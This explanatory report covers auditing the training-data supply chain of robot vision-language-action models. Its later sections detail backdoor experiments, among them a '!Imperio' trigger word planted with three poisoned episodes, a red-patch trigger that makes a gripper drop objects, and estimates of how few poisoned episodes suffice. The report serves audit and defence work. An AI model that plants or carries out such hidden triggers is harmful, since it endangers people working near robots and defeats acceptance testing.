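# Auditing the supply chain of pretrained robot policies: who can verify what a deployed vision-language-action model was trained on

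## What a vision-language-action model is and what an audit must establish

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images, a plain-language instruction and often the robot's current joint positions, and outputs movements for the robot. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the term to RT-2, a 2023 model. Its developers took a network already trained on web images and text and trained it further to write robot actions as if they were text. In robotics, a *policy* is any trained model that determines what a robot does next. Roboticists save and share a policy as a *checkpoint*, a file of the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts.

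Most robots that use a VLA run one that somebody else trained on recordings from many people. An audit of that supply chain tries to find out where a particular robot's weights came from and what data shaped them. As a hypothetical example, a small warehouse uses one robot arm to move boxes from a table into a bin. The warehouse bought the arm and its software from an integrator, a company that adapts policies to particular robots and sites. The integrator downloaded an openly released checkpoint, recorded fifty demonstrations of the task, trained the checkpoint further on them and installed the result. The arm works, and the owner would like to know what data its policy was trained on.

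### From camera images to joint targets

Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, worked with a set-up much like the warehouse's. They ran SmolVLA, a small open VLA, on a low-cost arm that had to pick up a Lego brick and place it on a black square. One camera hung above the table and another sat on the arm's wrist. For each prediction the computer passes the model one image from each camera, the instruction, and six numbers for the current positions of the joints. The model returns a *chunk*, a short series of targets for the six joints. In symbols:

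$$\theta(o_w, o_o, p, s) = \hat{A}, \qquad s \in \mathbb{R}^{6}, \quad \hat{A} \in \mathbb{R}^{n \times 6}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model, $o_w$ and $o_o$ are the wrist and overhead images, $p$ is the instruction, $s$ is the joint state and $n$ is the number of targets in the chunk.

*SmolVLA* (Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues, 2025) sets $n$ to 50, so one prediction turns two pictures, a sentence and six numbers into 300 numbers, or 50 sets of six targets. The arm carries out one set per control step, so at thirty steps a second the chunk takes about 1.7 seconds. In the paper's tests on real arms, the computer took new images only after the arm had finished the chunk, so nothing that happened in front of the cameras in the meantime could alter the movement.

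The model learned to grip a brick from training data rather than from a rule written by a programmer. Some 450 million weights determine how it turns a picture and a sentence into movement, but reading them does not directly show what the arm will do when given an unfamiliar word or object. Testers can learn how the arm behaves in the situations they think to try. For all other situations, the best guide is what the model learned in training, which depends on the data.

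The network does not have to run on the robot. Shukor and colleagues also supply software that lets the robot send its observations to a remote server and receive chunks back. All the models whose hardware Kadam and Parsa could identify run on desktop or data-centre graphics processors or on cloud chips, and robot-mounted computers handle at most one part of a split system. So the warehouse's weights may be stored in a cabinet beside the arm, or on a server that the integrator controls and can update overnight.

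### Three layers of training

A policy developer usually starts with a *backbone*, a vision-language model that its developer trained on images and text, mostly from the web, without robots in mind. The policy developer adds a component that outputs actions and trains the combined model on a large pool of *episodes*, each of which is one recorded demonstration. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, write an episode as a sequence of triples $(o_t, x, a_t)$ containing the observation at time $t$, the instruction, and the recorded action. During this robot pretraining, the computer runs the model on the observation and instruction, compares the output with the recorded action, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference, repeating these steps many thousands of times. *Fine-tuning* applies the same procedure to a small set of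 episodes from the target robot and task.

SmolVLA uses a compact backbone named SmolVLM-2. The policy was pretrained on about 23,000 episodes from 481 public datasets, then trained on fifty more demonstrations for each real-world task. On three tasks with a real arm, Shukor and colleagues report an average score of 78.3 percent with robot pretraining and 51.7 percent without it. An integrator with fifty demonstrations of its own therefore has good reason to start from a checkpoint trained on strangers' recordings.

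Training recipes vary. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) describes four training stages on top of a pretrained backbone, ending with reinforcement learning, in which the model improves through trial and reward. A few developers skip robot pretraining. In all these recipes, each stage starts from the weights produced by the previous one, so a fault introduced at one stage can carry over into later stages.

The backbone's original training data reaches a deployed robot most directly in SmolVLA, whose developers froze the backbone and trained only the action component, about 100 million of the 450 million weights. A robot running their release processes every image and instruction with backbone weights that robot pretraining did not change. By contrast, *$\tau_0$-VLA* (2026) first uses robot data to train the action component alone, then trains the backbone as well, and ends with a round of training on a few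 demonstrations for each deployment task.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights but does not necessarily remove unwanted behavior learned earlier. It directly corrects the model only on situations that occur in the fine-tuning episodes. If none of the warehouse's fifty demonstrations contains a certain odd phrase, nothing directly corrects the model's response to that phrase, and any behavior that earlier training attached to it may survive. That behavior may also fade as a side effect of other changes to the weights, but we can find out how often that happens only by experiment.

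In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) give a hypothetical example of a risk from the backbone. If a backbone's training text repeatedly pairs the phrase "for testing only" with instructions that suppress safety-related behaviour, a VLA built on that backbone could inherit the association, and anyone who inserted the phrase into a task instruction could exploit it. They add that roboticists often can't fully inspect the training data of the backbones they adopt.

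### Poisoning, backdoors and records

*Data poisoning* is the placing of harmful examples in training data. A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a *trigger* is present, such as a word, an object, an image pattern or a pose of the robot. Without the trigger the policy works as usual, so passing an acceptance test on site is weak evidence against a backdoor. For example, the arm that Bühler and Schutera poisoned kept its normal success rate on ordinary instructions.

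Poisoning and backdoors overlap but are distinct. Poisoned data can simply make a policy clumsy. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of security and privacy research on robots, point out that a backdoor can also arise without poisoned data from outside. They distinguish data poisoning from malicious fine-tuning, in which the attacker controls the training process or the released checkpoint and builds the behaviour into the weights. An inspector who found every contributed episode clean would therefore still have to ask who ran the training. The United States standards institute, NIST (2025), likewise classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage of the life cycle at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

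A *provenance record* documents where data or a model came from and what people did to it afterwards. For the warehouse, a decent record would name the downloaded checkpoint and its version, the person who recorded the fifty demonstrations, the training script and its settings, and the file that training produced. Such a record can be incomplete or false, so having one does not mean it can be trusted.

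### Who holds what

The evidence an auditor would want lies scattered among several parties. What each holds depends on the product and the contract, but a typical division looks like this:

| Party | Normally holds | Normally lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone developer | Web-scale training data, training code, logs, backbone weights | Knowledge of which robots use the backbone |
| Data contributor | Its own episodes and the circumstances of their recording | Knowledge of which policies used them |
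| Policy developer | The pooled episodes, training code, logs, checkpoint weights | The backbone's training data; first-hand knowledge of how contributors recorded |
| Hosting platform | Uploaded files, version history, account details | The training runs behind the files |
| Integrator | The downloaded checkpoint, its own episodes, fine-tuning code and logs, the final weights | Earlier training data and logs, unless the developers published them |
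| End user | The running robot, a contract, sometimes the weights file | Nearly everything else |
| Outside auditor | Whatever the others hand over, plus public files | Any right to more, unless a contract or law grants it |
| Regulator | Documents that the law obliges suppliers to keep or file | Routine access to data, code or weights |

One organisation can have several of these roles. Hugging Face hosts the community datasets that SmolVLA was trained on, and its staff helped train the model. An integrator that records all its own demonstrations is also a data contributor.

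Some policies are much more open than others. Shukor and colleagues released code, weights and training data together, and they note that many other developers share only weights. A large share of the papers that Kadam and Parsa surveyed describe training data in incompatible units or give no quantity at all. Calling a checkpoint "open" therefore means only that anyone can download it, and an auditor has to check separately whether the data and logs were released too. The warehouse owner, who has people working next to the arm, starts with less evidence than anyone in the chain that produced it. Gong and colleagues conclude more generally that all the suppliers must share responsibility with the final deployer.

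### The four audit questions

The owner's wish to know what went into the arm breaks down into four questions.

Establishing *identity* means checking that a file is the one the developer released. The integrator names a public checkpoint as its starting point, but it might have downloaded an altered copy from another account. If the original developer publishes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever any part of the file changes, the integrator can check its copy against the hash in seconds. Fine-tuning then changes the weights, so the file on the robot arm won't match any public checkpoint, and the owner can check it only against a hash from the integrator.

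An audit must establish the policy's *lineage*, meaning the models it descends from. The integrator may have started from a version that a third party had already fine-tuned for box handling, rather than from the developer's own checkpoint. That third party is then part of the supply chain, though its name may not appear in the paperwork.

An audit of *contents* must establish which data went into training. If someone discovers harmful episodes in a public dataset, the owner needs to know whether the checkpoint was trained on that dataset.

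*Exclusion* means that the model was trained on nothing outside the developer's list. The list may name 481 datasets that were all used in training and still omit a 482nd.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A file can be exactly the one the developer released and still carry a backdoor because a contributor poisoned the training data before the release. The hash would match, and every faithful copy would have the same backdoor. A supplier can document every ancestor model back to the backbone while nobody outside the backbone's developer knows what data the backbone was trained on. And knowing all the data behind the public checkpoint does little to help the warehouse if its arm runs something else.

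Contents and exclusion are separate conditions. Let $L$ be the data that the developer lists and $D$ the data that actually went into training. The list is right about contents if $L \subseteq D$, meaning that everything on it went in. Exclusion holds if $D \subseteq L$, meaning that nothing off the list went in. Both conditions must hold for $L = D$. If a developer dropped twenty of the 481 datasets before training and never corrected the list, exclusion holds but the list is wrong about contents. If the developer instead used all 481 and added an unlisted private dataset, the list is right about contents but exclusion fails.

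Exclusion is the hardest to establish. A single log entry can be good evidence that a dataset was used, but evidence that nothing else was used has to cover the entire training run, and for a VLA that means the runs behind all its layers. Even if $L = D$, the poisoned episodes may be on the list. With full answers to the four questions, the owner would know whose data to inspect and whom to hold responsible, but someone would still have to inspect the data.

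### Levels of access to the model

When records are missing or an auditor has reason to doubt them, the auditor can still examine the model itself. The extent of that examination depends on how much access the model's holder grants.

With access to *actions only*, which security researchers call black-box access, the auditor supplies images and an instruction and receives joint targets. Peng and colleagues devised black-box tests for membership inference, which judge whether a given episode was in the training data. The tester runs the model on the episode's recorded images, then either compares the generated actions with the recorded ones or measures how smoothly the generated actions follow one another. The warehouse owner can't run such a test just by filming the robot, and would need the integrator to provide a way to substitute stored images for the live cameras.

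An auditor with access to *output probabilities* can see how strongly the model favoured one action over its alternatives. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) explains that OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, divides each dimension of a movement into discrete steps and predicts them one at a time, much as a language model predicts words, assigning a probability to each candidate step. SmolVLA instead uses *flow matching*. It starts from random numbers and refines them in ten passes into a finished chunk of actions, without producing a list of probabilities over candidate actions. Kadam and Parsa describe flow matching as the current default in frontier systems, so for many of the newest policies an auditor cannot count on getting output probabilities and must work from actions or ask for the weights.

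With *weights and internal states*, or white-box access, the auditor can run the model on any input, record the intermediate values each layer computes, compare the weights with another checkpoint's, and train the model further to see what changes. Gong and colleagues add a gray-box category for someone who can see intermediate values or raw output scores but does not have the weights.

In the warehouse's case, anyone can have white-box access to the public checkpoint. But the policy that moves the arm is a different file, and only the integrator can open it unless the contract provides otherwise.

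## How training data reaches a deployed robot and where the record is lost

The warehouse's integrator can open the weights file, but the file holds only numbers. Any account of the training data has to come from records people kept during development. Most people who prepare training data focus on making training work and rarely think about later audits. How much of the record survives depends a good deal on how the developer released the policy.

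### From university labs to a fine-tuned OpenVLA

The best-documented chain begins with Open X-Embodiment, a pool of robot datasets that Google DeepMind and a large group of academic labs published in 2023. The collaboration's paper describes more than a million episodes from 22 kinds of robot, drawn from 60 datasets that 34 labs had already recorded for their own research. One of these is BridgeData V2, for which Walke, Black and colleagues (2023) collected roughly 60,000 episodes with a low-cost arm in 24 settings, many of them toy kitchens. People steered the arm in about 50,000 episodes, and a scripted program produced the rest. Crowd workers then wrote instructions to match the recordings. An episode's movement and instruction may therefore have different authors, and neither author's name is included in the policy's training inputs.

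To pool the data, the collaborators converted every dataset to one file format. For their own models, they also kept only one camera view per dataset, resized the images, and mapped each robot's commands to seven numbers: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. They did not align the robots' coordinate frames, so the same seven numbers can move two robots in different directions. The extra camera views and original joint readings may still exist in a lab's archive, but policies trained on the pool did not use them. An auditor needs the converted files as well as the originals, because a fault introduced during conversion would not appear in the originals.

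Kim, Pertsch and colleagues (2024), in *OpenVLA*, used about 970,000 episodes from Open X-Embodiment, which had by then grown to more than 70 datasets and two million episodes. They kept datasets with a single arm and at least one outside camera, and they deleted actions in BridgeData V2 that consisted entirely of zeros. OpenVLA can therefore be described as "trained on Open X-Embodiment" even though it saw less than half of the episodes.

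They also had to decide how often training should draw on each dataset. They largely took these *mixing weights* from the developers of Octo, an earlier policy, who had used their judgement to favour varied datasets and play down repetitive ones. If training makes $T$ draws in total, and dataset $i$ holds $n_i$ examples and receives a share $w_i$ of the draws, then the computer uses each of its examples on average

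$$E_i = \frac{T\,w_i}{n_i}$$

times. Suppose two datasets get equal shares and one has 100,000 examples while the other has 1,000. Each example in the small dataset then gets a hundred times as many uses. A list of dataset names hides this completely, which matters if the small dataset turns out to be the bad one.

The mixture weights can also change during a training run. Kim and colleagues initially gave DROID, a dataset of about 76,000 episodes, a 10 percent share of the mixture. The model learned it poorly, so they dropped it for the final third of training. A record of the mixture made on the last day would have omitted a dataset the policy had trained on for two thirds of the run. They disclosed the change in their paper, but a less careful team could easily have forgotten to.

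During training, each adjustment to the weights averaged over 2,048 examples drawn from across the mixture, so no weight comes from any one contributor's data alone. The configuration file in the OpenVLA release still lists statistics of the robots' actions under each dataset's name, because the software needs them to convert the model's outputs back into movements. But this is an ordinary text file, so anyone who re-uploads the model can edit it.

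### The web data underneath

OpenVLA's backbone, Prismatic-7B, combines three pretrained networks. Meta trained the language model, Llama 2, on two trillion *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and did not publish a list of the sources. Meta also trained DINOv2, one of the two image encoders, on 142 million images that it selected from a much larger web collection and did not release. Google trained the other encoder, SigLIP, on WebLI, an internal collection of web images and captions. Prismatic's developers joined the three networks and trained the result on about a million public examples, some of which contain text written by GPT-4.

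So a policy with open code, weights and robot data still depends on three bodies of data that its developers could not inspect. SmolVLA's text data is a little easier to trace, since Hugging Face published much of the training data for its language model. But SmolVLA's image encoder is also a version of SigLIP, whose training data cannot be traced past WebLI.

Sinha and colleagues distinguish robot developers who train directly on web data, and can at least curate it, from those who receive it through a backbone, who have less control over the data and more trouble removing what the model inherited. Most policy developers receive most of their data, by volume, through a backbone.

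### Copies of copies

The warehouse's integrator would probably adapt OpenVLA with *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction. For a weight matrix $W$, the adapted matrix is

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices with far fewer numbers than $W$. Kim and colleagues trained only 1.4 percent of the model's parameters this way and got nearly the same success rate as with full fine-tuning.

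As long as the integrator stores $B$ and $A$ in their own file, an auditor can see exactly which change came from the integrator. For convenience, developers often add the correction into $W$ and save one merged file. An auditor who knows the right $W$ can subtract it again. One who has only the merged file must first work out which checkpoint it came from. Other routine steps remove other parts of the record:

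| Step after release | What happens to the weights | What becomes hard to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Further training changes them throughout | The fine-tuning episodes and the exact starting version |
| Merging an adapter | The correction disappears into the main file | Which change came from which supplier |
| Averaging several models | Each weight becomes a blend of the parents' weights | How many parents there were, and their shares |
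| Quantisation | Rounding stores each weight in fewer bits | Small differences that could have identified a parent |
| Conversion to other software | The same values move into a new file layout | The match with the developer's published hash |

None of these steps is suspicious. Kim and colleagues found that rounding OpenVLA's weights to four bits cut the graphics memory it needed from 16.8 to 7.0 gigabytes, and that the model did about as well on their robot tasks. An integrator whose robot runs on a computer with limited graphics memory has good reason to do the same. But four bits allow only sixteen values, so the rounded file differs from the original almost everywhere, and comparing hashes cannot distinguish compression from tampering.

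### Community recordings behind SmolVLA

In the second chain, the recordings come from individuals. A practitioner moves a small "leader" arm by hand, a second arm copies it, and Hugging Face's LeRobot software saves the camera images and joint positions. The practitioner then uploads the episodes under an account name. Bühler and Schutera recorded their Lego demonstrations this way, with one experienced operator and 15 seconds per episode.

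The 481 community datasets behind SmolVLA contain a reported 10.6 million frames. They average about 48 episodes each, roughly what one person records to teach one arm one task. A typical contribution is therefore a by-product of a personal project, recorded in a bedroom or a student lab. The number of robot datasets on the platform that hosts them has kept growing since SmolVLA's release in 2025.

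Before Shukor and colleagues could use these recordings, they had to filter the datasets by robot type, number of episodes and general quality. Contributors had named their cameras inconsistently, so the team sorted the views by hand into a standard order. Many instructions were useless, and some were just placeholder text, so the team had a vision-language model look at the episodes and write short replacement instructions.

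The relabelling helps training but complicates an audit, because SmolVLA learned from sentences that the contributors did not write. If a contributor had hidden an odd phrase in an instruction, the new label might have removed it. If the labelling model misread a scene, it might have attached a wrong instruction to a recording that no one had tampered with. An auditor needs the original text, the rewritten text and the version of the labelling model to know which happened.

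Contributors can also revise or delete their uploads. The platform keeps a version history for each repository, so if a developer records the exact version of all 481 datasets, others can check them for as long as the repositories exist. A list of names without versions leads to whatever is stored under those names when someone looks them up.

Later fine-tuning can add intermediate models to the chain without making it easier to inspect. Bühler and Schutera trained the public SmolVLA checkpoint for 100,000 steps on 320 clean episodes, then trained three separate models from the result, each for another 40,000 steps. They published their code and datasets, but a commercial integrator might well keep such an intermediate model private and reuse it for every customer who wants boxes moved. Each warehouse owner would then have a policy derived from a model that no outsider had seen.

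### Open weights trained on private recordings

Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, has released weights for some of its policies but not most of the data behind them. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy trained on about 10,000 hours of robot data. Public datasets, including Open X-Embodiment and DROID, made up 9.1 percent of the mixture. The company's own recordings, from seven robot set-ups and 68 tasks, supplied the rest.

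The paper does give a rule for mixing them, in which a combination of robot and task with $n$ examples receives a weight proportional to $n^{0.43}$. A task with a hundred times as much data therefore gets only about seven times the weight. An outsider cannot use the rule to compute the mixture, because the values of $n$ for the private tasks are not public. Outsiders also cannot watch the private episodes or check how the company supervised the people who recorded them. Sinha and colleagues warn that a badly run collection effort can reward operators for volume over quality, and that a malicious operator could poison the data. Private collection limits the people who could do this to employees and contractors, which is an advantage over open uploads, but the customer has to take the company's word for how well it vetted them.

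The company added further data sources for its later models. For π0.5, whose weights it released in September 2025, it mixed in web data and recordings from about a hundred homes. For π\*0.6, which it described that November, it also used the robots' own attempts at tasks and corrections by human operators. An earlier version of the policy helped generate this last kind of data, so a complete record would need to identify that version and what it had been trained on.

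NVIDIA develops a family of humanoid-robot policies called GR00T. Its 2025 paper *GR00T N1* describes a training mixture of web data, human video, synthetic episodes and real robot recordings. In 11 hours, the team used simulation to turn a small set of human demonstrations into 780,000 synthetic episodes, equivalent to about 6,500 hours of demonstrations. It also used a video-generating model to produce 827 hours of new footage from 88 hours of real recordings, and another model to infer the actions the robot in the footage would have taken.

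NVIDIA published part of the simulated data. Even with all of it, the origin of a synthetic episode would be hard to trace, because one generated clip depends on a human demonstration, a video model with its own training data, a written prompt and an action-labelling model. Once the clip is in the pool in the same format as a real recording, an auditor can distinguish the two only if someone deliberately kept a label. A flaw in one seed demonstration or one generator can also appear in thousands of episodes, so the number of episodes is a poor guide to the number of independent sources.

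The newest model in the family, GR00T 2, moves further from robot recordings. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* describes it as a *world model* (a network that learns to predict how a scene will change) trained on human video and demonstrations from handheld devices. Such recordings need not show a robot at all. A person or program has to translate human hand movements into commands for a machine with different joints, and an auditor would want that step documented too.

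### Policies that the supplier keeps

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics is an example of the closed chain. The Gemini Robotics Team (2025) describes a large backbone that runs in Google's data centres and a smaller component on the robot that turns the backbone's output into quick movements. The developers recorded thousands of hours of demonstrations over twelve months on a fleet of two-armed robots and added web documents, code, images and other material. They do not offer the recordings or the main weights for download.

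The backbone was made by *distillation*, in which a smaller network learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. The larger model's training examples influence the smaller network through those outputs, but the smaller network may never process the examples themselves, so a list of the files used in the last training run would omit them.

When a supplier runs the model on its own server, the customer has no file to hash and so cannot use a hash to check which model controls the robot. The customer may learn that the supplier has replaced the model only from a release note or a change in how the robot moves. The same is true when an integrator runs an open policy on its own server.

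In 2025, Google announced a version of Gemini Robotics that runs on the robot, and selected testers can adapt it with 50 to 100 demonstrations. Running the model locally prevents Google from silently changing it on a server, as long as the customer controls updates. The customer still can't use local access to determine what data the model was trained on.

One advantage of the closed chain is that a single company handles most of the steps and could keep better internal records than a few hundred volunteers. If a regulator or a contract forced disclosure, there might be more to disclose. Without disclosure, outsiders can't tell whether the company kept such records.

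### Why the owner cannot rebuild the record

Suppose the warehouse owner decides to trust nobody and reconstruct the history. OpenVLA is close to the best case, because its developers released the training code, the mixing weights and the final model, and the robot data is public. The obvious test is to repeat the training and compare. Kim and colleagues used 64 NVIDIA A100 processors for 14 days:

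$$64 \times 14 \times 24 = 21{,}504 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

A single processor of that type would need about two and a half years. At an assumed rental price of two dollars an hour, the run would cost about $43,000, not counting storage, staff and failed attempts. A large company could afford that, but the owner of one robot arm almost certainly would not pay it.

That figure covers only the robot training. Meta reports 184,320 GPU-hours for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, more than eight times as much, and repeating that training would also require Meta's data. Robot training takes more compute for the newer policies too. NVIDIA reports about 50,000 GPU-hours for GR00T N1, on faster H100 processors.

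If the owner pays for retraining anyway, the new weights will almost certainly differ from the published ones. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, $(0.1+0.2)+0.3$ gives 0.6000000000000001, while $0.1+(0.2+0.3)$ gives 0.6. Training on 64 processors involves a vast number of such sums. Their order can vary with the hardware, the software version and the timing of messages between machines, and tiny discrepancies early in the run alter every later step. The program also reads the examples in a random order, which makes a larger difference unless the developer saved that order.

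A mismatch would therefore prove nothing. The owner could compare how the two policies behave, but one would expect them to behave similarly on ordinary tasks even if the original had a backdoor.

Inspecting the data is an alternative to retraining. At an assumed 15 seconds per episode, watching OpenVLA's robot data once would take

$$\frac{970{,}000 \times 15}{3{,}600} \approx 4{,}042 \text{ hours},$$

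or about two years of 40-hour weeks for one person. The assumption is reasonable. Bühler and Schutera's episodes last 15 seconds, and DROID's 350 hours spread over 76,000 episodes give an average of nearly 17. The community data behind SmolVLA is far smaller. If all of it runs at 30 frames a second, its 10.6 million frames come to about 98 hours, which one patient person could watch in two and a half weeks. For policies of that size, the cost of viewing is a poor excuse for not looking.

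Random sampling reduces the number of episodes a reviewer must watch when bad episodes are common. If 1 percent are bad and the reviewer recognises every bad one, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one, since $1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$. But if only three episodes among 970,000 are bad, the reviewer would have to watch about 200,000, or more than 800 hours, to have an even chance of seeing one.

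The weaker assumption is that reviewers would recognize a poisoned episode. A video shows only what the cameras recorded, but the policy also learned from the recorded action values, which someone can change without altering the video. Reviewers would need software that plots the actions next to the images, and they would have to know what a wrong action looks like for each robot. Bühler and Schutera call it an open question how few poisoned episodes an auditor could still detect, and how that number changes as datasets grow larger and more varied.

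The owner can't get this far with the other chains. Nobody outside Physical Intelligence can watch most of π0's data, and a Gemini Robotics customer doesn't have the weights to compare with the result of a repeated training run. The exception is the integrator's own fifty demonstrations. At 15 seconds each, they last less than thirteen minutes in total, so the owner could reasonably insist on watching them before paying for the arm.

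### One platform and its prospective owner

Much of the surviving record is on Hugging Face's servers. SmolVLA depends almost entirely on the company, which hosts the community recordings, the policy and the backbone, and maintains the LeRobot software that fetches them. Hugging Face also hosts the OpenVLA and GR00T weights. But Google hosts the original Open X-Embodiment files in its own cloud storage, and Physical Intelligence distributes its π checkpoints from a Google storage service. The LeRobot team also converted π0 for its own software and put that copy on Hugging Face, so many π0 users get the model there instead.

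On 3 September 2026 NVIDIA announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. NVIDIA says that more than 200,000 companies use the platform and that it holds over 3 million models and 500,000 datasets of all kinds. NVIDIA also describes itself as the largest contributor, with more than 500 models and 250 datasets.

NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face is not complete. Two unnamed people told Reuters that the US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would let NVIDIA capture a basic distribution point for AI (carried by NDTV as *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*). Stan (2026) covered the inquiry on 28 October in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Such questions are routine in large mergers and may lead to nothing. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) expected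 scrutiny in Europe as well.

In mid-November, Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026) still gave the first half of 2027 as the expected closing date. The article appeared after Jensen Huang, the chief executive who had made NVIDIA's promises about the platform, resigned. NVIDIA has since announced that the board reinstated him, but the episode shows that an executive's promises may need to outlast his time in the job.

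Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to models from every developer and that nobody would have to use NVIDIA's chips. Most of the public argument has been about the chips. Fortune's *Hugging Face goes from a scrappy startup named after an emoji* (2026) reports a debate over whether the platform will subtly favour models built for NVIDIA hardware.

Robot policies raise a more direct conflict of interest. If the deal closes, NVIDIA, which already owns GR00T, will also own the platform that distributes several rival models and the team that helped build one of them, SmolVLA. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) points out that ownership will show NVIDIA which models are gaining popularity and which datasets customers download. A robotics start-up's dataset downloads give a fair outline of its research plans.

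Hugging Face's version histories and account details may be an auditor's only evidence of who uploaded a dataset, when, and what it contained at the time. If the disputed dataset were one of NVIDIA's own, the auditor would be asking a subsidiary for evidence about its parent. In its announcement, NVIDIA did not commit to keeping those histories or giving outsiders access to them. There is no sign that NVIDIA intends to misuse or discard them, and Hugging Face made no firm public guarantee of permanent storage as an independent company.

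Records could also be lost if NVIDIA's rivals leave Hugging Face. The Indian Express suggests that competing chip makers may rely less on the platform under NVIDIA, and cites OpenAI's decision to withdraw its models from the coding tool Cursor after SpaceX bought Cursor's parent company. If robot developers also moved their files, old links would break, and a policy trained in 2025 might name datasets that are no longer at the stated address. An integrator can protect itself cheaply by keeping its own copy of every checkpoint and dataset it uses, with the version identifiers, from the day it downloads them.

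## Where a backdoor can enter and what the experiments show

An integrator that archives a checkpoint also archives any backdoor in it. Researchers have planted backdoors in VLAs at three points in the supply chain. A data contributor can upload altered episodes that a developer later trains on. A supplier that fine-tunes a policy for a customer can insert a backdoor during training. Anyone who publishes a base checkpoint, or re-uploads an altered copy of another publisher's, can insert one before users download the file.

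After planting a backdoor, an attacker still needs the trigger to reach the right robot. Published experiments have triggered backdoors with a word in the instruction, an ordinary object such as a mug, a coloured patch in the camera image, or the pose from which the arm starts moving. Someone who can type instructions can supply the word, and someone who can walk up to the table can place the mug, but setting the starting pose takes hands-on access to the arm. A common object could also set off a backdoor by accident.

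MuTRAP, an attack covered in news reports in October 2026, targets a language-model planner, which breaks an instruction into steps and leaves the movements to other software. Because such a planner is a different kind of system from a VLA, the reports provide little evidence about VLAs.

### Contributed episodes

Bühler and Schutera ran the experiment most similar to the warehouse case, using SmolVLA on a real arm. In their scenario, the attacker can only add episodes to a dataset. They trained one policy on 320 clean episodes, a second on those episodes plus one poisoned episode, and a third on those episodes plus three poisoned ones. Each policy then made 120 attempts to put the Lego brick on the square, 30 with an ordinary instruction and 90 with the word "!Imperio" somewhere in the instruction.

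The policy trained with three poisoned episodes failed all 90 attempts that included the trigger word. The arm moved to one fixed pose wherever the brick lay. With ordinary instructions it succeeded about half the time, the same as the policy trained on clean data. Bühler and Schutera attribute this modest rate mainly to randomly placed bricks, a 30-second limit and a small training budget. They also ran the policies on 80 held-out recorded episodes and compared the predicted joint angles with the operator's. With ordinary instructions, all three policies did equally well. The poisoned policy would therefore pass both an integrator's acceptance test on the arm and an offline comparison against recordings.

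The policy trained with a single poisoned episode succeeded in 6.7 percent of attempts (6 of 90) when the trigger word was present, compared with about 50 percent on ordinary instructions. But the policy trained only on clean data also did worse with the trigger word, succeeding in 27.8 percent of attempts (25 of 90). About half of the drop therefore comes from the strange word itself rather than from the poisoning.

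The remaining gap is too wide to be due to chance in the 90 attempts. But Bühler and Schutera trained only one policy on each mixture, so nobody knows how much of the gap another training run would reproduce. The arm also kept moving in roughly the right direction and missed, as an unpoisoned policy might. The result with three episodes is stronger evidence because the arm went to the planted pose, which a policy merely disrupted by an unfamiliar word would be unlikely to do.

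Bühler and Schutera then project their result onto the community data behind SmolVLA. Three poisoned episodes among 323 are just under 1 percent, and 1 percent of the roughly 22,900 community episodes is

$$0.01 \times 22{,}900 = 229,$$

which they give as approximately 230. An attacker would have to contribute about five community datasets of average size. The episodes would cost almost nothing to make, since the method recycles frames from existing recordings.

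Bühler and Schutera did not train a policy on such a mixture, and they call the effect at that scale an open question. Their projection assumes that the effect depends on the share of poisoned data, but research on language models suggests that it depends on the number of poisoned samples. Souly and colleagues, whom they quote, found that 250 poisoned samples could reliably poison language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. If robot policies behave the same way, an attacker might need far fewer than 230 episodes, since three were enough in the small experiment. The figures 230 and 250 are close only by coincidence. Souly and colleagues measured a count that stayed nearly constant across models, while the 230 comes from scaling up a percentage. The units also differ, because one robot episode supplies hundreds of training examples.

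Other differences would make the attack harder. Bühler and Schutera poisoned the last dataset that the policy trained on, which covered one task in one room. In the community pool, the poisoned episodes would be diluted by recordings of many other tasks, and the integrator would fine-tune on clean demonstrations afterwards. Bühler and Schutera also made each poisoned episode by repeating a single still image for 15 seconds, so a reviewer who opened one would probably notice. The SmolVLA team's relabelling might also have removed the trigger word.

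An attacker may need even less than 1 percent of the data when the target behaviour is simple. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DropVLA*, assume an attacker who can alter a few fine-tuning episodes but has no access to the model or the training code. They fine-tuned OpenVLA on 432 demonstrations from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks on which researchers commonly test robot policies. At their lowest setting they poisoned 0.31 percent of the episodes:

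$$0.0031 \times 432 \approx 1.3$$

One or two episodes were enough to plant the backdoor. When a red patch appeared in the camera image, the simulated gripper opened within 0.05 seconds in 98.7 to 99.8 percent of test runs. In the warehouse, this would look like a dropped box. Without the patch, the backdoored policy kept at least 98.5 percent of the clean policy's success rate, so an ordinary test of the task would have shown almost no difference.

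Xu and colleagues found words unreliable as triggers at such low levels of poisoning, which seems to conflict with the Lego experiment. But the studies used different models and defined a successful attack differently. Xu and colleagues counted only a release at a precise moment, whereas Bühler and Schutera counted any failure to place the brick. Neither result refutes the other, but they show that a figure from one set-up is a poor guide to what will happen in another.

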